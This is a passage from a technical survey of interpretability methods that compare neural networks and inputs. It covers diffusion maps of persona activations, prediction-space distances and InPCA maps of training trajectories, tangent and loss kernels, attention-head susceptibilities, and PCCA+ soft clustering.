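where ρᵢ is the median distance from point i to those neighbours. The kernel is therefore narrower where points are dense. He describes the resulting walk as approaching the Laplace–Beltrami operator, but the recipe has no separate density correction, so in general uneven sampling still affects the coordinates.

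At layer 50, the first diffusion coordinate separated assistant-like roles from theatrical ones, with the intermediate roles between them. Its eigenvalue was about 0.83, which corresponds to a timescale of roughly five steps, and the later eigenvalues declined slowly without a clear gap. PCA had already found a similar axis at layer 40, where one component explained more than 40% of the variance among the roles' average vectors, so the diffusion map mainly confirmed a variable that a simpler method could find. The second diffusion coordinate spread out the assistant-like roles more than PCA did, but Bongartz warns that with only 21 personas this could be an artefact.

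The roles' answers also differ in format and prose style. In his examples, the default assistant and the reviewer use bold headings, while the hermit starts with a stage direction about closed eyes. A coordinate that tracked these differences would separate the roles just as well as one that tracked the character the model was playing. To test which of the two a coordinate tracks, one could ask every role to answer in the same format, or have the model read identical text in different roles.

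Bongartz argues that the roles lie on a curved manifold, but his result is good evidence only of clusters. Many pairs of roles were 0.25 to 0.35 apart in straight-line distance, but their diffusion distances ranged from 0.3 to more than 1.5 and were smaller for pairs in the same category. He reasons that the two distances would be proportional on a flat manifold, but clusters can break the proportion even there. In the four-point example, diffusion distance greatly exaggerates the separation between the two pairs, although all four points can easily lie on a flat surface.

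He also tried a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, on two tasks where the expected structure is known. With prompts about the twelve months, PCA recovered a circle by layer 4, while the diffusion map did so only in later layers and less symmetrically. With sums, products and powers of small numbers, the first two diffusion coordinates separated the three operations better than the first two principal components at nearly every layer. His score divides the variance between groups by the variance within them, which favours diffusion maps because they pull points in the same cluster together. PCA might also separate the operations on its third or fourth component. Training a classifier on the activations and testing it on new prompts would be a fairer comparison.

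On the first coordinate, the roles in Llama were mixed for about 35 layers, then separated abruptly between layers 35 and 40, stayed apart until about layer 65, and merged again near the end. But Bongartz also found the roles separated on the third coordinate from layer 20 to layer 40. A diffusion map numbers its coordinates by eigenvalue separately at each layer, so much of the abruptness may come from the numbering.

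The same problem would arise across checkpoints. In the earlier example of a layer with a brightness unit of ±10 and a cat unit of ±1, training might gradually increase the cat unit to ±11. The pattern that contrasts cats with other photographs would become the first coordinate once the cat unit passed ±10. A plot of the first coordinate across checkpoints would then show cats separating from other photographs all at once, even though the network changed gradually. To avoid this, we can match coordinates between checkpoints by their values on the same inputs instead of by their rank. When the two units are nearly equal in size, software may return any mixture of the two patterns, so we have to compare the pair of coordinates as a whole.

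## Similarity between outputs and the shape of training trajectories

We can compare networks by their outputs without matching their units or the coordinates computed from them. In prediction space, a network's coordinates are its output probabilities on a fixed set of inputs. For N inputs and C classes, the space has N(C − 1) dimensions, because the probabilities for each input sum to 1.

This makes networks with different architectures comparable, as long as they sort the same inputs into the same classes. It also removes some arbitrary differences between networks with the same architecture. Swapping the first two units of the toy network, for example, changes its snapshot but not its position in prediction space.

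### Distances between sets of predictions

Mao and colleagues measure the distance between networks u and v by the Bhattacharyya distance per sample:

d_B(u, v) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pᵤ(c) pᵥ(c)),

where pᵤ(c) is the probability that network u gives to class c for input n. The inner sum is the overlap of the two predictions. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if neither network gives any probability to an answer the other considers possible. For example, if one network answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6, the overlap is √0.54 + √0.04 = 0.93, and this input contributes 0.067 to the average.

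Two points in prediction space are useful landmarks. "Ignorance" assigns the same probability to every class on every input, and "truth" assigns probability 1 to the correct class. A network's overlap with truth on one input is the square root of the probability it assigns to the correct class. Its distance to truth is therefore half the cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective for classifiers.

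The Hellinger distance uses the same overlaps but treats all N predictions as a single probability distribution over complete lists of answers. The overlap of two such distributions is the product of the overlaps on the individual inputs, and the distance is 2(1 − product). Suppose we compare two pairs of networks on 1,000 inputs. The first pair has an overlap of 0.99 on every input and the second has an overlap of 0.90:

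| Overlap on each input | Product over 1,000 inputs | Hellinger distance | Bhattacharyya distance per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 1.9999 | 0.010 |
| 0.90 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ | 2.0000 | 0.105 |

In another example of distance concentration, both pairs are almost at the maximum Hellinger distance of 2, although the second pair's predictions differ about ten times as much as the first's.

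Quinn, Clement and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing probabilistic models*, derive the Bhattacharyya distance from the Hellinger distance with a trick from the physics of disordered magnets. They imagine R independent copies of a system, which raises the overlap between two distributions to the power R. The Hellinger distance per copy is then proportional to (1 − overlapᴿ)/R. For an overlap of 0.9, this is 0.001 with 1,000 copies, 0.1 with one copy and 0.1053 with a hundredth of a copy. As R approaches zero, it approaches −log 0.9, or 0.1054. A hundredth of a copy has no physical meaning, but taking the limit changes only the long distances, because the two measures agree apart from a constant factor when distributions are nearly identical. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021), a review, compares both limits on a grid of four spins. With many copies, all the points become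 practically perpendicular, while in the limit of zero copies the map shows which systems have spins that align and which have spins that oppose each other.

We could also avoid saturation without a logarithm by computing the Hellinger distance separately for each input and averaging the results, which gives 0.02 and 0.20 for the two pairs in the table. The Bhattacharyya distance differs from this average mainly when predictions are far apart, because it becomes infinite if, on even one input, no answer gets nonzero probability from both networks.

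### Intensive PCA

Mao and colleagues map networks with a method that Quinn and colleagues introduced, intensive principal component analysis (InPCA). It has four steps:

1. Compute the matrix D of Bhattacharyya distances between all pairs of networks.
2. Centre it by subtracting each row's average and each column's average and adding back the overall average. Multiply the result by −½ to get W.
3. Find the eigenvectors of W and sort them by the absolute size of their eigenvalues.
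4. Multiply each eigenvector by the square root of the absolute value of its eigenvalue. The entries are the networks' coordinates.

If D contained squared straight-line distances, this would be ordinary PCA and no eigenvalue would be negative. Bhattacharyya distances can produce negative eigenvalues. InPCA keeps the coordinates that belong to them, but differences along those coordinates subtract from the squared distance.

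Three networks that answer a single yes-or-no question are enough to show why. They say "yes" with probability 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01. The undecided network is 0.256 from each of the others, which are 1.614 from each other. If we read these as squared distances, the plain distances are 0.51, 0.51 and 1.27. No flat drawing can show this, since two points that are each 0.51 from a third can be at most 1.02 apart. InPCA gives these coordinates:

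| Probability of "yes" | First coordinate (adds) | Second coordinate (subtracts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.635 | 0.128 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.256 |
| 0.01 | −0.635 | 0.128 |

The squared difference between the first two networks is 0.403 on the first coordinate and 0.148 on the second. Subtracting the second from the first gives the original distance, 0.256, up to rounding. Quinn and colleagues found the same arrangement for 2,000 biased coins, where the first coordinate corresponds to a coin's bias and the second to its variance.

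InPCA reproduces every distance exactly when all its coordinates are used. Some coordinates add to the squared distance and others subtract from it, so two points that look far apart in a plot can be close if these contributions nearly cancel. In Mao and colleagues' map of image classifiers, some well-trained networks appear more than 4 units from truth, although their actual distance to it is below 0.2.

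InPCA and diffusion maps can start from the same distances, but a diffusion map's kernel practically discards the long ones. For example, exp(−D/0.1) is 0.00005 for networks at a distance of 1 and 0.000000002 at a distance of 2, so the random walk almost never jumps directly between networks that far apart. InPCA has no bandwidth and uses every distance directly, so the longest distances have the most influence on its leading coordinates.

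Quinn and colleagues compared InPCA, a diffusion map and t-SNE on a model of the early universe with six adjustable parameters, using the same distances between the model's predictions for all three. In each, the first coordinate followed the size of the early fluctuations in density. The second coordinate followed the Hubble constant (the expansion rate of the universe) in InPCA, but in the diffusion map it followed a parameter that describes how the fluctuations vary with scale. They prefer InPCA's second coordinate because the Hubble constant varied widely in their sample and should have a large effect. That is a good reason if we want the largest differences in the predictions, but it doesn't make the diffusion map's coordinate wrong, because a diffusion map ranks patterns by slowness instead of size.

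### 150,000 image classifiers

The main study of training in prediction space is by Mao and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024). They trained networks of six architectures on CIFAR-10, from a residual network with 0.3 million weights to one with 43.9 million, and varied the optimiser, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and random seed. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 10 classes, prediction space has 450,000 dimensions. They also trained a smaller set of networks on ImageNet and recorded them at 792 points in total.

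They report how much of W the leading coordinates preserve, a quantity known as explained stress:

| Predictions compared | First 3 dimensions | First 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | 84% | 96% |

So networks with very different designs stay within a small part of prediction space throughout training. The percentages measure explained stress, not variance. Explained stress is 1 minus the square root of the discarded share of the squared eigenvalues, so it gives little weight to a long tail of small eigenvalues. If one eigenvalue were 10 and fifty others were each 1, the first dimension would explain 42% of the stress but only 17% of the variance. Mao and colleagues also use a more direct measure, the total error in the reconstructed distances. By this measure, ten dimensions preserved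 56% of the distances between predictions on test images.

As with diffusion maps, three coordinates needn't mean three independent variables. The coins have only one parameter but already need two InPCA coordinates.

Mao and colleagues define an index called progress to compare runs that learn at different speeds. If we use the square roots of the probabilities as coordinates, the shortest path from ignorance to truth is an arc on a sphere. A network's progress is the position of the point on this path nearest to its outputs, from 0 at ignorance to 1 at truth. On a single yes-or-no question, a network is a third of the way along when it gives the right answer probability 0.75, and two-thirds of the way at 0.93.

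High progress doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Mao and colleagues prove that a ten-class network that is always completely confident has a progress of 1 even if it is wrong on two-thirds of the images. In their experiments, however, progress was closely related to accuracy, with R² = 0.95 for errors on training images and 0.88 for errors on test images.

They defined the distance between two runs as the average Bhattacharyya distance at equal progress, and found:

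- **Architecture** mattered most. Runs clustered mainly by architecture, with convolutional networks apart from fully connected networks and vision transformers. The differences were clearer on test images, where fully connected networks tended to make the same mistakes as one another.
- **The optimisation method** came second, and only for convolutional networks did it separate the runs clearly. Learning rate, weight decay and augmentation generally made little difference, except that augmentation split the test trajectories of fully connected networks and transformers into two groups.
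- **Size** changed the speed more than the route. The large residual network followed nearly the same path as the small one but made more progress for the same number of updates. The same was true of two residual networks on ImageNet.
- **The random seed** hardly mattered. At equal progress, a network's median distance from the average of its counterparts with other seeds was about 0.05.

The finding about size also matters for closure, because two networks can be at the same point in prediction space and move away from it at different speeds. Their position alone therefore isn't enough to predict where they will be after the next hundred updates, though it may still be enough to predict the direction they will move.

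Standard ways of setting the initial weights put most networks near ignorance, which could explain why their paths are so similar. Mao and colleagues tested this by first training networks on random labels, using three random labellings and ten sets of initial weights for each, and then switching to the true labels. The networks came within 0.1 to 0.5 of ignorance, although the shortest path from a random labelling to truth stays at least 0.83 away from it. By a progress of about 0.27, usually within three epochs, most of them were within 0.15 of networks that had started from ignorance. On test images they later left the usual path and ended with higher error, so the initial training on random labels had a lasting effect on how they generalised.

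Some networks stray from the common path. At about 1,500 of the recorded points, the networks were no more accurate than random guessing but were far from ignorance, because their predictions were confident or uneven. More than half of the runs containing these points eventually reached zero training error.

The first of the three leading dimensions mainly tracks distance to truth, and so the training loss, which a researcher would already know without a map. The other two are more informative. Mao and colleagues built a new map from only four points: ignorance, truth, an average of networks early in training and an average of networks late in training. They then placed the other networks on this map. After they excluded the networks furthest from truth, it preserved distances about as well as the first eight dimensions of the original map. They suggest that all the networks learn the same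 easy images first and the same difficult ones last. This would explain why the runs share a detour from the shortest path, on which all images would improve together.

They also checked whether the results depend on InPCA. Replacing the Bhattacharyya distance with a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of the distance between distributions, gave slightly higher explained stress in smaller experiments. It also stretched out the end of training, because it puts truth infinitely far away. Ordinary PCA on the probabilities explained 91% of the variance in three dimensions for training images and 86% for test images. So the choice of distance changes the shape of the map but not its low dimensionality. In the PCA map, architectures with nearly identical paths looked clearly different, and the cloud of outlying networks disappeared.

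PCA distorts the map because it treats equal changes in probability as equally large, so raising the probability of the right answer from 0.50 to 0.51 moves a network as far as raising it from 0.99 to 1. Under Bhattacharyya distance, the second change is a hundred times as large as the first (0.005 compared with 0.00005). For a researcher who cares only about which answer a network ranks first, both measures exaggerate the changes at the end of training.

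### Why the manifold has few dimensions

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, explain the low dimension with a model simple enough to solve exactly. In linear regression, let r be the list of errors on the training inputs. Each step of gradient descent changes it to

r_next = (I − αK) r,

where α is the learning rate and K is the matrix of dot products between inputs, divided by their number. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − αλ at every step. With α = 0.5 and eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, ten steps leave 0.1%, 60% and 95% of the error along the three directions. The model has learned the first direction, begun on the second and hardly touched the third.

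In real data the eigenvalues fall off very steeply, as the paper shows for images, text and sounds, so only a few directions change much before training ends. The paper calls such data "sloppy", a term from systems biology for models in which most combinations of parameters barely affect the predictions.

If the starting weights are tiny, every run begins with almost the same errors and follows almost the same curve. Larger starting weights scatter the starting points, which adds many small dimensions. In the theory, the dimension depends on how steeply the data's eigenvalues fall, how large the true weights are compared with the starting ones, and how long training lasts. When the true weights were more than about nine times as large as the starting ones, fewer than three dimensions captured 95% of the variance for a wide range of data and training times.

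These proofs cover linear regression and kernel machines, which are linear models on fixed features. A deep network changes its features as it trains, so the result extends to deep networks only by analogy. The best support for the analogy is an experiment on CIFAR-10, in which linear classifiers trained along a manifold quite similar to that of deep networks, although the linear classifiers couldn't fit the data perfectly. A map computed from the linear models alone represented the deep networks nearly as well as a map computed from all the models. Much of the shape therefore seems to come from the task rather than from anything specific to deep networks.

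In a related test on artificial data, the earlier *PNAS* study found that when networks started near ignorance, ten dimensions explained 87% of the stress, whether the data were sloppy or varied equally in all directions. So sloppy data aren't necessary for low-dimensional trajectories if all the runs start in the same place. With ten different starting points, ten dimensions still explained 85%. This is not very surprising, because ten straight paths from ten starting points to one destination always fit into ten dimensions. Random walks can also look low-dimensional under PCA, so high percentages need to be compared with a baseline.

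Mao's doctoral thesis, *The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (2025), develops the broader hypothesis that training on typical data explores only a low-dimensional region of the functions a network could compute. It suggests that this may explain why simple training methods succeed and why the trained networks generalise. *A picture of the space of typical learnable tasks* (2022) reports that networks trained on different tasks also share a low-dimensional structure.

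### Maps of language models

A language model assigns a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens at every step, so storing all these probabilities takes a lot of space. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) represents a model by a list with one number per text, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that text. After the lists are centred, the squared straight-line distance between two models' lists, divided by the number of texts, is approximately twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models. In a test on 287 models that split text into tokens the same way, the squared distances had a correlation of 0.90 with an estimate of the divergence. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) points out that this method puts models with different architectures, and checkpoints from one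 training run, in the same space.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) applied PCA to these coordinates throughout pretraining for the Pythia models, a family of language models in several sizes with public checkpoints. The leading components took similar values for all sizes, so the trajectories overlapped, but they were separate in a t-SNE plot of the same data. Both plots are accurate, because the sizes share the large changes that training produces, while smaller differences between the sizes determine which checkpoints are nearest neighbours. A diffusion map with a narrow bandwidth might well separate the sizes for the same reason. The overlap resembles the result for large and small residual networks, although it concerns a different distance and only one family of models.

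Hellinger distance works well when each point is a single prediction, because there is no product over thousands of inputs to push the distances to their maximum. *Density estimation with LLMs* (2024) gave language models samples from an unknown distribution and used InPCA to track how their estimates of it changed as they saw more samples. Each point was one probability curve, and two dimensions captured about 90% of the variance in Hellinger distance.

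### What outputs leave out

The main argument for output-based similarity is that it ignores internal differences that don't affect the tested behaviour. In the layer with a brightness unit of ±10 and a cat unit of ±1, it isolates the one variable that the output depends on. It has the same advantage in real networks. Mao and colleagues found that the weights of networks with the same configuration but different seeds don't lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and that the leading components explain less and less as they add seeds. Judged by their weights, these networks would seem nearly unrelated, although their predictions are almost the same throughout training.

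Models' outputs also differ in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compared language models by the probabilities they gave to possible continuations. The average distance was 0.20 between copies of one model at different numerical precisions and 0.51 between different models. Some models were far apart but had similar scores. The paper also grouped models by how often their answers disagreed. Voting among four models scored 0.60 when they came from the same group and 0.76 when they came from different groups, because models from different groups made different mistakes.

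But agreement between outputs depends on the inputs we test. Suppose one network tells bananas from apples by colour and another by shape. They will agree on almost any ordinary collection of photographs and differ only on something like a green banana. If a test set of 10,000 photographs contains one green banana, on which the networks' outputs have an overlap of 0.2, that photograph adds only 0.00016 to the distance between them. The typical difference between random seeds is 0.05, so a map would show the two networks as practically the same.

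Mao and colleagues found that their map of training predictions looked much the same when they computed it from 500 images instead of 50,000, though maps from small samples of test images were more diffuse. The similarity is reassuring about the map's overall shape, but it also shows that any one unusual input has little effect on the map. To find a rare but dangerous behaviour, we would have to choose inputs that are likely to trigger it and look at the largest differences as well as the average.

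Two networks that give the same output for every input may still compute it differently. One could add two numbers and square the sum, while the other could add the squares of the numbers to twice their product. A researcher who wants to monitor or edit the intermediate steps needs to know which method the network uses, and can't learn this from its outputs.

The coordinates in these maps also describe whole networks. We can know that a network is halfway from ignorance to truth without knowing which activations changed. We can use output-based similarity to map inputs instead of networks, as Quinn and colleagues did for a network that reads handwritten digits. They treated each of 10,000 test images as a point and compared images by the probabilities the network gave to the ten digits. After one epoch the points formed a cloud, and after 2,000 they formed ten clusters. But those clusters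 only reflect the ten answers the network learned to give. If the network detects whether a digit contains a closed loop and uses that to choose between 3 and 8, a map of its outputs will show the choice but not the loop detector.

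## Similarity in response to small weight changes

A small change to a network's weights can separate two inputs that have the same output. This gives a second kind of behavioural similarity, in which two inputs are alike if the same weight changes affect the network's outputs, or its losses, on both of them in the same way. Suppose a network's output is w₁a + w₂b, where a and b are the activations of two hidden units and both weights equal 1:

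| Input | a | b | Output | Change if w₁ rises by 0.1 | Change if w₂ rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

P and Q have the same output, so any comparison of outputs treats them as identical, but they depend on different weights. P and R have different outputs but depend on the same weight.

### The tangent kernel

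The gradient of the output on one input is the list of rates at which that output changes with each weight. Write the gradients as the rows of a matrix J, with one row per input and one column per weight. In the example the rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0). The empirical neural tangent kernel is JJᵀ, the matrix of dot products between gradients:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 2 |
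| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Each entry measures how much training on one input changes the output for another. If we move the weights by 0.1 times P's gradient, the output rises by 0.1 on P and 0.2 on R, and doesn't change on Q.

The counterpart JᵀJ compares weights instead of inputs. Two weights have a large entry if the outputs that respond to one also respond to the other. In the example, the entry is 5 for w₁ with itself, 1 for w₂ with itself and 0 for w₁ with w₂.

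JJᵀ has eigenvalues 5, 1 and 0, and JᵀJ has eigenvalues 5 and 1. The non-zero eigenvalues always match. If JJᵀu = λu, multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives

JᵀJ(Jᵀu) = λ(Jᵀu),

so Jᵀu is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue. (It can't be zero unless λ is.) For λ = 5, the pattern over inputs is u = (1, 0, 2), which covers P and R, and Jᵀu = (5, 0), which is the weight w₁. *Fruit of Preterition* values this pairing because each pattern describes both a set of inputs and the weights they depend on. It also saves computation, since a network with a billion weights has a JᵀJ with 10¹⁸ entries, while JJᵀ for a thousand inputs has only a million.

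The kernel is a sum of contributions from the layers, and each contribution has two parts. Consider a weight from unit j in one layer to unit k in the next. The output changes with that weight at a rate of zⱼsₖ, where zⱼ is the activation of unit j and sₖ is the sensitivity of the output to the total input of unit k. For a fully connected layer and a single output, multiplying these rates for two inputs x and x′ and adding up over all j and k gives

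(layer's contribution) = [z(x)·z(x′)] × [s(x)·s(x′)].

The first factor is an activation-based similarity. The second is large when the output is sensitive to the same units in the next layer on both inputs. If the output depends on entirely different units for the two inputs, the layer contributes nothing to their similarity, even if their activation vectors are identical. *Fruit of Preterition* gives a more general version and guesses that the activation part is better for finding features, while a layer's whole contribution is better for finding circuits, which are groups of weights that work together.

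The choice of weights also matters, as the layer with a brightness unit of ±10 and a cat unit of ±1 shows. The output does not depend on the brightness unit, so the weights leading into it contribute nothing to the kernel. But for the two weights leading out of the layer, the gradient is the activation vector, such as (10, 1) for a bright photograph of a cat. Brightness dominates the dot products of these gradients even though its weight is zero, because a small increase in that weight would raise the output on every bright photograph and lower it on every dark one. The tangent kernel therefore includes variables that the network could easily start using, as well as those it uses now.

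The arbitrary scale of each hidden unit causes a related problem. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the gradients for the incoming weights shrink to a tenth and those for the outgoing weights grow tenfold. Their contributions to the kernel therefore change by factors of 1/100 and 100.

The tangent kernel is also a first-order approximation, accurate only for very small changes. For example, if a unit's total input is −0.01, its incoming weights have a gradient of zero, although a slight change could switch the unit on. Calculating the kernel also takes a lot of computation. For a Pythia language model with 14 million weights, the gradients of a single output on 780,000 inputs would contain about 11 trillion numbers, and the model has about 50,000 outputs, one for each possible next token.

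Small networks trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number) are a good test of the kernel, because researchers know what these networks compute once they generalise. The first layer computes cosines of each number, and the second combines them into cosines of the numbers' sum and difference. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) compares the kernel's leading eigenvectors with these known features. Any such comparison depends on when in training the kernel is computed. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) reports that on this task the tangent kernel barely changes until the network fits its training data, and changes drastically afterwards.

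### The loss kernel

Instead of computing gradients, we can make many small changes to the weights and record the losses. Researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, have developed this approach with collaborators since 2025. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define the similarity of inputs z and z′ as the covariance of their losses ℓ:

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)].

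The weights w vary at random around the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−γ|w − w*|²/2).

The first factor favours weights with a low training loss L, and the second keeps them near w*. Adam and colleagues sample from this distribution using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of training data, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise. Dividing K by the two losses' standard deviations gives a correlation R.

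The loss kernel is closely related to the tangent kernel. For small weight changes with covariance matrix Σ, K is approximately gᵀΣg′, where g and g′ are the loss gradients on the two inputs. Because weights with low training loss are favoured, Σ is small in directions that would raise that loss. But if γ is very large, the pull towards w* dominates, Σ is nearly the same in every direction, and R approaches the cosine between the two loss gradients. The pull also depends on distance in raw weights, so rescaling a unit still changes the kernel. Adam and colleagues cite this scaling problem as a reason to distrust individual gradients, and hope that a future version of their kernel will avoid it.

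They prove that if two tasks depend on separate sets of weights, their losses have zero covariance. The training loss is then a sum of two parts that share no weights, so the probability above is a product of two factors and the two sets of weights vary independently. They concede that the weights in real networks may not separate so neatly.

To test the prediction, they trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97. They mapped 10,000 problems with UMAP, using 1 − R as the distance, and found separate clusters for addition and division, plus a small one for division problems that start with zero. Covariances between the tasks were close to zero. This was an easy test, though, because each task had its own input tokens, so the weights that represent those tokens were separate from the start.

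The larger experiment used the image classifier Inception-v1 and 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. The UMAP plot separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and had regions for dogs, birds and musical instruments. A photograph's 30 nearest neighbours shared categories with it in WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, more often than expected by chance, even though Adam and colleagues excluded neighbours with the same label.

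Adam and colleagues had a good reason to exclude the final layer's weights. At some settings, noise in these weights raises or lowers the loss on all images with the same label together. The researchers could recover the labels perfectly after ten steps of sampling from an untrained network. A map that groups images by label is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything about the images.

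The result also depends on γ. Neighbours tended to share a colour when γ was low and a WordNet category when it was high. Like the bandwidth in a diffusion map, γ partly determines which variable appears, and agreement with WordNet is weaker evidence if a researcher chose γ because it produced that agreement. The kernel is also closest to a plain comparison of gradients when γ is high. Computing the cosines between loss gradients on the same photographs would show how much the sampling adds.

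Adam and colleagues repeated the UMAP plot at several checkpoints. There was almost no structure before training. By step 710 animals and objects had begun to separate, by step 1,388 dogs formed a cluster, and by step 3,290 many smaller groups had appeared. The plot had settled by step 5,298. This supports the idea that broad distinctions form before fine ones, but the structure was judged by eye. Measuring the overlap with WordNet at each checkpoint would make the judgement more reliable.

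Their most convincing result doesn't depend on a map. They gave 1,000 training images wrong labels, which the network could learn only by memorising them. The variance of the loss, K(z, z), averaged 2.14 on these images and 1.11 on the others, and a mislabelled image had a higher variance than a normal one about 96% of the time.

Computing the loss kernel for ImageNet took three hours on four A100 GPUs. It required 75 million loss calculations, one for each of 10,000 photographs under each of 7,500 sampled sets of weights, but no separate gradient for each photograph.

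### Susceptibilities in a language model

The loss kernel shows which inputs respond alike, but not which parts of the network are responsible. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure the response of one component at a time. Their components are attention heads, which move information between the positions in a text. For a head C, a context x and a next token y, the susceptibility is

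χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ(x, y; w) − L(w)],

where φ_C is the rise in the overall loss when only the weights of C change.

The formula describes how the average of φ_C would change if y followed x slightly more often in the training data. Raising the share of these cases by h changes the loss by about hΔL, which multiplies the probability of each set of weights by about exp(−nβhΔL), where n is the size of the data set. Weights with a high ΔL become less likely, so the average of φ_C changes at a rate of −nβ Cov[φ_C, ΔL]. Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility.

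After each head's average is subtracted, the sign of the susceptibility suggests how the head affects y. If changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make y less likely, the susceptibility is negative, and Baker and colleagues infer that the head promotes y. If those changes tend to make y more likely, the susceptibility is positive, and they infer that the head suppresses y.

In a language model with 3 million weights and two layers of eight heads, the first principal component of each layer's susceptibilities explained 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other. It was nearly the same for every head and mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, so a method that kept only the components with the most variance would have discarded it. But it separated the five heads of the "induction circuit", which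 continues repeated sequences, from the other heads. For example, after "the cat" has appeared once, this circuit helps to predict "cat" when "the" appears again. Earlier work had identified these five heads by other means, and the same division appeared in four separately trained models.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model through training. They represented each token in its context as a point with 16 coordinates, one susceptibility per head, and plotted the points with UMAP at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. The points first formed a thin, elongated shape, which thickened between steps 9,000 and 17,500 as repeated sequences separated from other tokens. Among the repeated sequences, the share of variance along the second principal component rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. In previous measurements, most of the induction circuit's development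 occurred in the same period.

A gradual change can look sudden when it is shown in only four plots. Wang and colleagues tracked the average susceptibilities throughout training, and these had started rising slowly at about step 2,000.

The plots also contained an unexpected "spacing fin" of space characters that follow other spaces. On average, points further out along the fin had more spaces before them, and the average susceptibilities also varied with the number of preceding spaces. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, but they don't know how it would do so. They also say the fin probably depends on how this model splits text into tokens, which produces many separate spaces.

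*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) switched to the Pythia model with 14 million weights and searched for clusters directly, using UMAP only for illustration. The researchers computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and subtracted each token's average over all heads, because the uniform pattern would otherwise have dominated the distances. They then linked each point to its nearest neighbours and looked for groups with low conductance, the share of a group's link weight that leads outside it. Conductance is also the probability that a random walker in the group leaves at the next step, which was 0.053 for each pair in the earlier example of four points.

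Their algorithm finds such a group by ranking points with personalised PageRank, a random walk that keeps returning to one starting point, and cutting the ranking where conductance is lowest. It then removes the group and starts again elsewhere. This is the closest of the Timaeus methods to a diffusion map, but it produces separate groups instead of coordinates.

Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters. Asterisks that mean multiplication fall in different clusters from those that mark italics, while the variable names h, u and y share a cluster when they follow a multiplication sign. So the clusters don't just reflect which token comes next. One would still expect some grouping by token, because losses on the same next token depend on the same output weights.

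About half of the clusters (259) matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on a larger Pythia model. Gordon and colleagues also recomputed the links using susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion weights. With these links, the original clusters had a conductance clearly below 1, the value for random groups, so some of the structure persists in the larger models. But a new search of those models found only 241 to 358 clusters. They suggest that sampling may be harder in larger models, distances may be noisier in higher dimensions, or responses to more patterns may overlap. Estimating susceptibilities also requires separate sampling for each head, which Baker and colleagues consider the main obstacle to scaling up.

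### Soft groups from slow patterns

These clusters have hard boundaries, so a token that fits two patterns has to go in one. A method from molecular simulation, robust Perron cluster cluster analysis (PCCA+), gives each point a degree of membership in every group. It starts from a Markov matrix, so we could apply it to any similarity measure that produces one. The method has four steps:

1. Count the eigenvalues before the spectral gap, including the one that equals 1. This number, m, is the number of groups.
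2. Use each point's values on the m leading eigenvectors as its position.
3. Find m corners among these positions. Start with the point furthest from the origin, then repeatedly add the point that makes the enclosed shape as large as possible.
4. Write each position as a weighted average of the corners. The weights add up to 1, and they are the point's memberships.

The method works best when the groups are nearly separate. As *Markov State Modeling of Sliding Friction* (2016) explains, m completely separate groups produce m eigenvalues equal to 1, and every membership is either 0 or 1. All the points in a group have the same position, and the m positions are the corners of a simplex, which is a line segment for two groups, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Weak links between the groups slightly lower all but one of the eigenvalues and spread the points at each corner into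 a small cloud. In molecular simulations, according to *Assessing transition rates as functions of environmental variables* (2022), the corners represent stable shapes of the molecule and the edges represent transitions between them.

The example of four points in two pairs has two eigenvalues before the gap, 1 and 0.895. The constant eigenvector doesn't distinguish the points, so their positions lie on a line, with one pair at 1 and the other at −1. The fifth point, which the Nyström formula placed at 0.84, has a membership of (0.84 + 1)/2 = 0.92 in the first group and 0.08 in the second. We can still get hard groups by assigning each point to the group where its membership is largest.

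The memberships also define a smaller Markov chain. If χ is the matrix of memberships, P the original Markov matrix and D a diagonal matrix of the long-run shares π, the coarse matrix is

P_coarse = (χᵀDχ)⁻¹ χᵀDPχ.

For the four points, this gives the exact two-state chain found earlier, with a 0.947 probability of staying in the same pair.

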